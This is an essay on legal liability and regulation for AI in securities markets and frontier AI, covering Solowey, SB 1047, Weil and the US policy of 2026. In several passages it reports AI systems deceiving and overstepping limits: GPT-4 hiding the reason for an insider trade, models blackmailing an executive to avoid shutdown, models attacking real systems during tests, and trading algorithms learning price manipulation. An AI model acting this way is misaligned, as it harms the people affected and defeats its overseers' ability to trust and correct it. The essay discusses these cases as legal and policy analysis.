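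His argument from product liability is weaker because it rests on current law, which Congress can change. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would create a federal product liability claim against both developers and deployers of AI systems.

### A worked example of the least cost avoider

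Solowey gives no figures for the costs he compares. In an example with invented figures, each user at risk of breaking securities law could avoid doing so by paying $300 for legal advice, or the provider could prevent the same violations by building a filter for $1 million in total.

If 1,000 users are at risk, advice at $300 each costs $300,000 in total. That is less than the provider's $1 million filter, so the users are the cheaper avoiders. If 10,000 users are at risk, advice costs $3 million and the filter still costs $1 million, so the provider is the cheaper avoider. The two costs are equal at about 3,333 users ($1,000,000 ÷ $300).

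Solowey compares one person's legal bill with the cost of the provider's whole compliance programme. The programme almost always costs more, but a liability rule applies to all users at once. His conclusion might still be right, depending on how many users are at risk and how much a filter costs, but he doesn't measure either.

Solowey could fairly reply that the cost of a filter would not stay fixed, since he expects that a provider would have to deal with "every possible permutation" of securities violation. Suppose the provider also had to spend $200 per user at risk on checking unusual requests. The break-even point would rise to 10,000 users, where both options cost $3 million. If those checks cost $300 or more per user, the provider would never be the cheaper avoider. A filter that blocked lawful requests would also burden everyone else.

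Legal advice helps only people who know they need it. Solowey assumes a "known and specific activity", such as a plan to sell shares to friends. Someone who tells an AI agent to make money may not know that it is about to break the law, and so would have no reason to call a lawyer.

His conclusion is stronger for professional firms. A broker-dealer already pays for compliance staff, can see its own trades and decides what information a model receives. Courts seem to lean the same way. According to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, they have consistently pointed to whoever deployed an AI system as responsible for its actions.

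### Illegal trades that nobody ordered

The best evidence for something like the FAIRR Act comes from experiments in which software broke the rules without being told to. Rauterberg and his colleagues built a simulated stock market and trained algorithms to trade in it. Each algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average price of the day's trades weighted by volume. The researchers rewarded the algorithms only for profit.

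The algorithms learned to trade at a loss to move the benchmark. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm has a contract to sell a million shares at the day's average price. It buys heavily, overpaying by $30,000 and pushing the average up by 10 cents. The contract brings in an extra $100,000, for a net gain of $70,000. A person who did this deliberately would probably be guilty of manipulation. Two different training methods produced the same behaviour. Other traders gained from the algorithms' losing trades, so they had little reason to report them. The losses fell mainly on outsiders with money tied to the benchmark.

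This result is difficult for Solowey. He wants regulators to ask whether AI changes the character of an activity before they write a new rule, and here it does. The law against manipulation requires intent, but the people involved intended only to make a profit. If courts insist on intent, a firm can profit from manipulation by training an algorithm and not asking how it makes money.

Solowey's 2023 essay contains a partial answer, because negligence in training or supervising an agent does not require intent. A firm that gave an algorithm a stake in a benchmark and never tested whether it would push the price has arguably been careless. But negligence is a common law claim for someone who can prove a loss, and it would not let the SEC bring a manipulation case. The experiment is also more informative about the trading firm than about any upstream supplier. The firm chose the goal and held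 the contract, so Solowey could accept liability for the firm and still oppose it for the maker of a general-purpose model.

Alternatively, courts may not need to find a guilty human mind. The scholars Gervais and Nay, whose argument the law firm Jones Walker summarises, point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. If courts did the same for AI agents, Solowey could keep the requirement of intent without giving firms an easy way to avoid liability. This would suit his preference for adapting old law, though it would expose firms to more liability than he seems to favour in his 2024 article.

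Experiments with language models raise more doubts about leaving providers out of liability. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* describes the experiment that Wang cited, in which GPT-4 made an insider trade and hid the reason. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pressured the model with a failed search for good trades, a forecast of a falling market and a message from its manager about poor results. An employee then passed on a tip, such as news of an unannounced merger, and warned that trading on it was not allowed. When the model traded anyway, it usually wrote in its reasoning that the trade was wrong.

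A brokerage could reduce this risk by keeping inside information away from the model, but it could not easily remove the tendency to deceive, which came from the provider's training of the model. The provider may therefore be the least cost avoider for that general tendency, even if the brokerage is the least cost avoider for most securities violations. Manabat adds that the researchers knew which trade to look for because they had planted the tip. A real compliance officer would not know which trade to look for, and the model does not always give a true answer when asked.

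These experiments have limits. The researchers designed the situation to provoke misconduct, the models misbehaved inconsistently, and Manabat knew of no real case in which a misaligned model had committed insider trading. Solowey could add that human traders also break rules under pressure, and that firms already have a duty to supervise trading. FINRA applies its supervision rules to AI systems too. Manabat considers such duties useful but insufficient, and wants firms to adopt specific policies on AI and insider trading.

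### Agents with brokerage accounts

By the summer of 2026, ordinary investors could let software trade for them. Robinhood allows customers to connect an AI agent from another company to a separate account, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). The agent can see all of the customer's accounts but can trade only with money in the separate one. Customers may approve each trade or let the agent act alone. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer accepts all the risk of the agent's trades, and Robinhood is not responsible for the losses.

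Suppose such an agent places large orders that it plans to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. This is spoofing, which is illegal in futures markets under a statute that requires intent to cancel. Under Solowey's approach, the customer might be liable as the principal if a court decided that an instruction to make money covered spoofing. The developer might be liable if it had advertised the agent as a trader or tested it carelessly. Robinhood's terms could settle liability between Robinhood and the customer, but they could not take away the misled traders' rights.

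Solowey compares individual users only with the AI provider, but in this arrangement Robinhood may be better placed than either to prevent violations. It sees every order and can limit what agents do for all its customers at once, as it did when it confined them to a separate account. In the worked example, its costs would be closer to those of the provider's filter than to those of the customer's legal advice. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. The first criterion is close to the least cost avoider test. The second would treat a party's wealth as a reason to hold it liable, which Solowey rejects, but it addresses the problem that a model has no money and a customer may not have enough.

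In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri would instead vary the standard of liability according to the system's purpose, how predictable the harm was, how independently the system acted and how closely people supervised it. A company that used an autonomous system without safeguards to prepare documents for a share offering would face strict liability. One that used AI under close supervision to help draft routine reports would be liable only for intentional wrongdoing. Choudhuri shares Solowey's fear that blanket liability for unforeseeable conduct would discourage innovation, but wants regulators to audit AI systems at the points where they connect to the market.

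Solowey's rules work better where one company both builds an agent and runs it. Manabat describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional firm's emails. The model learned from them that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models, and most of them used blackmail at high rates, though the researchers had written the prompts to imply that blackmail was the only way to protect the model's goals.

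Suppose an AI developer used such a model in its own offices, and the model blackmailed a real employee. Under Solowey's approach, any liability would fall on the developer, since it both trained and ran the model and there was no outside customer to blame. Its liability would depend mainly on whether it had trained and supervised the model with reasonable care. The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the blackmail, but that argument is harder to make now that Anthropic has published its results. Courts can tighten a common-law standard in this way without new legislation, though only after something has gone wrong.

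If a customer's AI agent broke the law with a brokerage account, the developer, the platform and the customer could each blame the others. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm, calls on Congress to act promptly, and contrasts this with the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators tried with cryptocurrency. Solowey considers slow adaptation a strength of the common law, but his case is weaker if millions of people start using trading agents before the courts decide who is responsible for them.

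Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee raised this question with the SEC in June 2026. In *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), from Rep. Bill Foster's office, they complained that AI developers had worked "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" and asked whether existing law was sufficient. They wanted a written answer by July 31, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

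The 2023 FAIRR Act never became law, but Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version on August 6, 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, 2026). According to *FAIRR Act*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, the bill would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI for brokers, dealers, securities issuers and certain other market participants. The bill would also make clear that using AI does not excuse a firm from securities law.

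On that summary, the new SEC rules would fall mainly on the firms that Solowey thinks can prevent violations most cheaply. He would still have reason to object to detailed requirements set in advance, and to ask what they add to brokers' existing duty of supervision. The benchmark experiment suggests that the rules could add a requirement for firms to test trading algorithms for price manipulation, intended or not, before letting them trade.

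## Biden's AI order, California's SB 1047 and the limits of his case

Solowey wrote mainly about finance, and he kept that focus even when discussing AI policy for the whole economy. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. The order was nearly 20,000 words long and covered subjects ranging from biosecurity to government hiring. Solowey responded the same week with a short post for Cato, mostly about the few provisions addressed to financial regulators.

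The order's firmest demands applied to developers of powerful models. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that meet certain technical specifications and pose a serious risk to security and the public. Companies that provide large amounts of computing power would have to report on foreign customers who used it to train large models suited to malicious hacking. Solowey describes these duties without criticizing them, saying only that they could conceivably affect a financial company that developed or used such a model.

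Solowey's complaint about Biden's order concerns the financial agencies. The order gave some departments specific tasks, such as a Treasury report on cybersecurity for financial institutions, but it "encouraged" most financial regulators to "consider" using their powers "as they deem appropriate". The CFPB might consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias. The SEC and the Federal Reserve might consider rules on fraud, discrimination, privacy and what Solowey calls "(supposed)" risks to financial stability. The order gave no guidance on how to confirm that AI had created a new or greater risk, or how to count the benefits that would be lost because of a rule. Solowey feared that officials would take the order as a call to regulate quickly.

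The order's vague wording also left agencies free to do nothing, and the SEC had proposed its rule on predictive data analytics three months earlier without such encouragement. So the order was probably not the main cause of the overreach that worried Solowey. Biden could have addressed his complaint by asking agencies to first determine what AI had changed and what a rule would cost.

The reporting duties might even have helped with the first question. Solowey puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, but developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. Officials who cannot see that evidence will struggle to meet the burden, even if the risk is real.

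Biden's order did not stay in force under Trump. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which removed earlier federal guardrails and left responsibility for AI with the private sector, according to *A make-or-break moment for the AI economy* (2025), an op-ed reposted on QOSHE.

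### What SB 1047 would have required

California tried to go further than Biden had. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also applied to any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the thresholds for operations.

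The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

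Developers would have had duties at each stage:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure that they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. They had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
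- Once the model was in use, they had to hire an independent auditor every year, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, both far less than the $500 million of damage in the definition of critical harm. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

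Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) reports that developers and industry groups objected that the bill regulated how companies build models rather than the harm people do with them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that nobody would want to build on an open model that its developer might have to shut down. Late amendments, however, limited the main shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and liked that it left developers to write their own protocols. Anthropic gave it measured support and expected that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years.

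Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, though smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic uses of large models. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

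### Applying Solowey's tests to the bill

Solowey appears to have published nothing on SB 1047, state AI laws or preemption, so any judgment reached by applying his tests to the bill is not his own opinion.

Solowey's preference for judging outcomes counts against SB 1047, because a developer whose model never hurt anyone would still have had to give the state a protocol, an audit and an annual statement. Computing power and cost are also poor measures of danger, as Newsom pointed out. An earlier version of the bill covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have applied to developers who reached the same ability more efficiently. The final text dropped that clause and relied on the agency to update the threshold.

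SB 1047 addressed Solowey's opening question, whether AI changes the risk, better than its critics acknowledged. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model, so a developer would not have been responsible for a critical harm if its chatbot had only repeated what was in a public library. The state would have had to show that the model added something, which is close to what Solowey asks of regulators.

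The bill's standard of care also resembles the negligence standard in Solowey's 2023 essay for the Cato Institute. He expected that the developer of a "ChaosGPT bent on world destruction" would find it hard to escape liability under that standard. SB 1047 directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Wiener's original draft had called for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The legislature changed this to "reasonable care". Some supporters complained that this weakened the bill, but the change remained.

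The bill still differs from ordinary negligence law mainly in timing. A negligence claim normally has to wait until somebody is hurt, whereas the bill would have let the attorney general go to court over an imminent threat. Solowey argues for waiting because courts can adapt the standard as they learn from real disputes. His argument is good for disputes over bad investments but much weaker for disputes over an epidemic.

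The least cost avoider may also change. Solowey expects users to avoid securities violations by consulting a lawyer, but someone who plans to release a pathogen will not consult one, and the threat of damages will hardly deter them. The law has to rely on another party to stop the attack, and the developer is an obvious candidate because it can test the model, filter its answers and protect it from theft.

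The developer isn't the only party that might prevent an AI model's misuse. A laboratory supplier that checks its orders might stop a pathogen at less cost than the developer could, and a power grid's operator might be best placed to repair the flaw that a hacker needs. Solowey's test would require comparing these costs, and the text of SB 1047 contains no such comparison. But once a developer lets the public download a model, it can no longer filter the model's answers or shut down the copies. Any precautions that only the developer can take must then come before release, which is when the bill would have required them.

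### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, thought SB 1047 was too lenient on developers. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he supported the safeguards in the May 2024 version of the bill but wanted developers to pay for harm caused by their frontier models even if they had been careful.

He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make such models reliably safe, so a developer can follow every recognised practice and still release something dangerous. Under a fault-based rule, someone has to prove that the developer neglected a precaution, which is extremely difficult if nobody had yet thought of a better one. A developer therefore has much less reason to improve on current practice than to match it. Strict liability would give it a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has listed.

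Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. Under the legal test Weil quotes, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. He thinks training a model with more than 10^26 operations meets both conditions, though he admits courts may hesitate to treat software this way. A developer could also argue that the relevant activity is using a model, which is very common, rather than training one.

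Weil and Solowey differ most over innovation. Weil argues that if a model brings society more benefit than harm, building it should still be profitable after the developer has paid for the harm. That holds only if the developer collects enough of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, earns its developer $2 billion after costs and does $3 billion of damage. Society gains $7 billion on balance, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion, so it doesn't build the model. Solowey wants regulators to count this kind of lost benefit. Weil could answer that the government should subsidise useful models openly instead of making the victims bear the cost.

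Strict liability and negligence both have a problem with very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion, including its insurance, and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $200 million. A safety measure that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $2.5 billion but the developer's expected liability by only $100 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to adopt it. This is true under strict liability, and the problem is worse under negligence, where a careful developer might owe nothing.

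Weil calls such risks uninsurable and proposes to charge for them early, through punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that suggest a catastrophe had been reasonably likely. In the example, expected liability falls $4.8 billion short of expected harm. If there is a 40 per cent chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $12 billion would close the gap ($4.8 billion ÷ 0.4), and the safety measure would pay for itself as long as it also halved the chance of a near miss. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the damages would have to be $48 billion, which the developer doesn't have. Weil's remedy therefore works well only for dangers that produce frequent near misses.

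He would also make developers of hazardous models buy liability insurance. This would raise the amount that victims could recover, and an insurer would have to accept the risk before a model was released. The final bill had no insurance requirement. It allowed punitive damages only under an existing section of California's Civil Code, which reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud, so an honest developer with a dangerous model would not have owed them. Weil also criticised basing the civil penalties on the cost of training a model, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

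### Harms too large to compensate

No form of liability can deal with a disaster that destroys the courts or leaves nobody to sue. The common law also improves through mistakes, which works only if they are small enough to survive. Solowey's approach has no obvious way to handle a first disaster so severe that there would be no later cases in which to apply its lessons.

In his 2023 essay, Solowey acknowledged that people had described the stakes of AI policy as "potentially unbounded losses", both from existential risk, the possible destruction of humanity, and from missing out on massive benefits. He called a technical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve human interests, "a vital necessity". But he chose to write about investment advisers "in the interest of starting small", because society has more experience with financial regulation than with restraining a superintelligence.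 He offered agency law as a "baby step" that might push developers in the right direction.

If both losses are unbounded, his advice to weigh benefits and risks equally gives no answer. The comparison is easier if a rule only delays the benefits. Suppose that AI would bring equal benefits every year for a thousand years unless a catastrophe ended them. A one-year delay gives up a thousandth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the benefits are counted over only fifty years, the same delay gives up 2 per cent of the total, and the reduction in risk would have to be twenty times larger. Someone dying of a disease that AI might soon cure has good reason to judge the delay over the shorter period.

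Nobody can measure the risk precisely, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Solowey puts it on whoever wants the rule. That makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad answers, since officials can see the harm and correct it later. But if an error is permanent, evidence from harm comes too late, and advocates of a rule can only point to tests, near misses and theory.

Precaution can also do lasting damage if a government never gives up the powers it gains. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would put AI and advanced computing under comprehensive government control.

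By then there was better evidence of near misses than Solowey had in 2023. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of control during tests, and Sanders called for a pause in AI development. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute opposed the pause in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026). He attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to human error, because the testers had accidentally given the models internet access and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. He takes the OpenAI case more seriously because that model carried out a more complex attack than its testers had intended. He wants companies to build better test environments, and argues that a pause would let attackers catch up with those who defend computer systems.

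Londoño makes a reasonable case against a general pause, but if a simple mistake in setting up a test can let a model into other people's computers, that is also a reason to require care during testing. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure their models, be able to shut them down and report incidents in which a model acted on its own and raised the risk of critical harm. Londoño does not propose any such legal duty.

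Other Cato writers are also wary of broad controls. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argues that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would direct new governance at clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, or at cases where uncertainty about the rules holds up important work. Weil's uninsurable risk is a textbook market failure, because the developer gets the profit while strangers bear most of the possible loss. An official who agreed could use Solowey's tests to design a narrow rule, such as a duty to test the most capable models for a few specified dangers before release.

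### State and federal law since the veto

Wiener later introduced a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular safety standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. Late amendments narrowed it further. According to a later Assembly analysis, only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, and the maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The bill also provides for reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and confidential summaries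 of the risks from models that developers use internally.

This is much closer to the approach that Solowey and Schulp defended against the SEC. Disclosure may work better here than for retail investors, because the readers include officials and specialists who can judge a safety framework. But a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, later cut to five years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to LawAI. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", WLF (2026) reports. The Justice Department then intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat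 in the House released a draft Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and preempt certain state laws for three years.

A Cato Institute post supports federal action on the ground that AI is almost always a matter of interstate commerce. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent states produce ideas that a single regulator would miss, and wants Congress to set only a minimum standard. Solowey has some reason to be careful about preemption, because he relies on the common law, and most negligence and agency law is state law. A federal statute that displaced every state rule on AI could remove the liability he wants in place of regulation. The 2025 moratorium eventually included an exception for "generally applicable" laws, which would probably have preserved ordinary negligence claims.

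Congress had not settled the matter by the midterm elections of November 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want heavy-handed rules and the president to threaten a veto, and hopes the result will be a light-touch compromise.

The Trump administration had by then started its own review of frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, condemns "overly burdensome regulation" but asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine which models the review covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.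 Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order rules out mandatory licensing, though Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that companies may find it risky to refuse.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the review as a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered. Solowey had complained that Biden's order gave agencies no clear way to confirm a new risk. Trump's order does provide a test, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is a good one while the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished.
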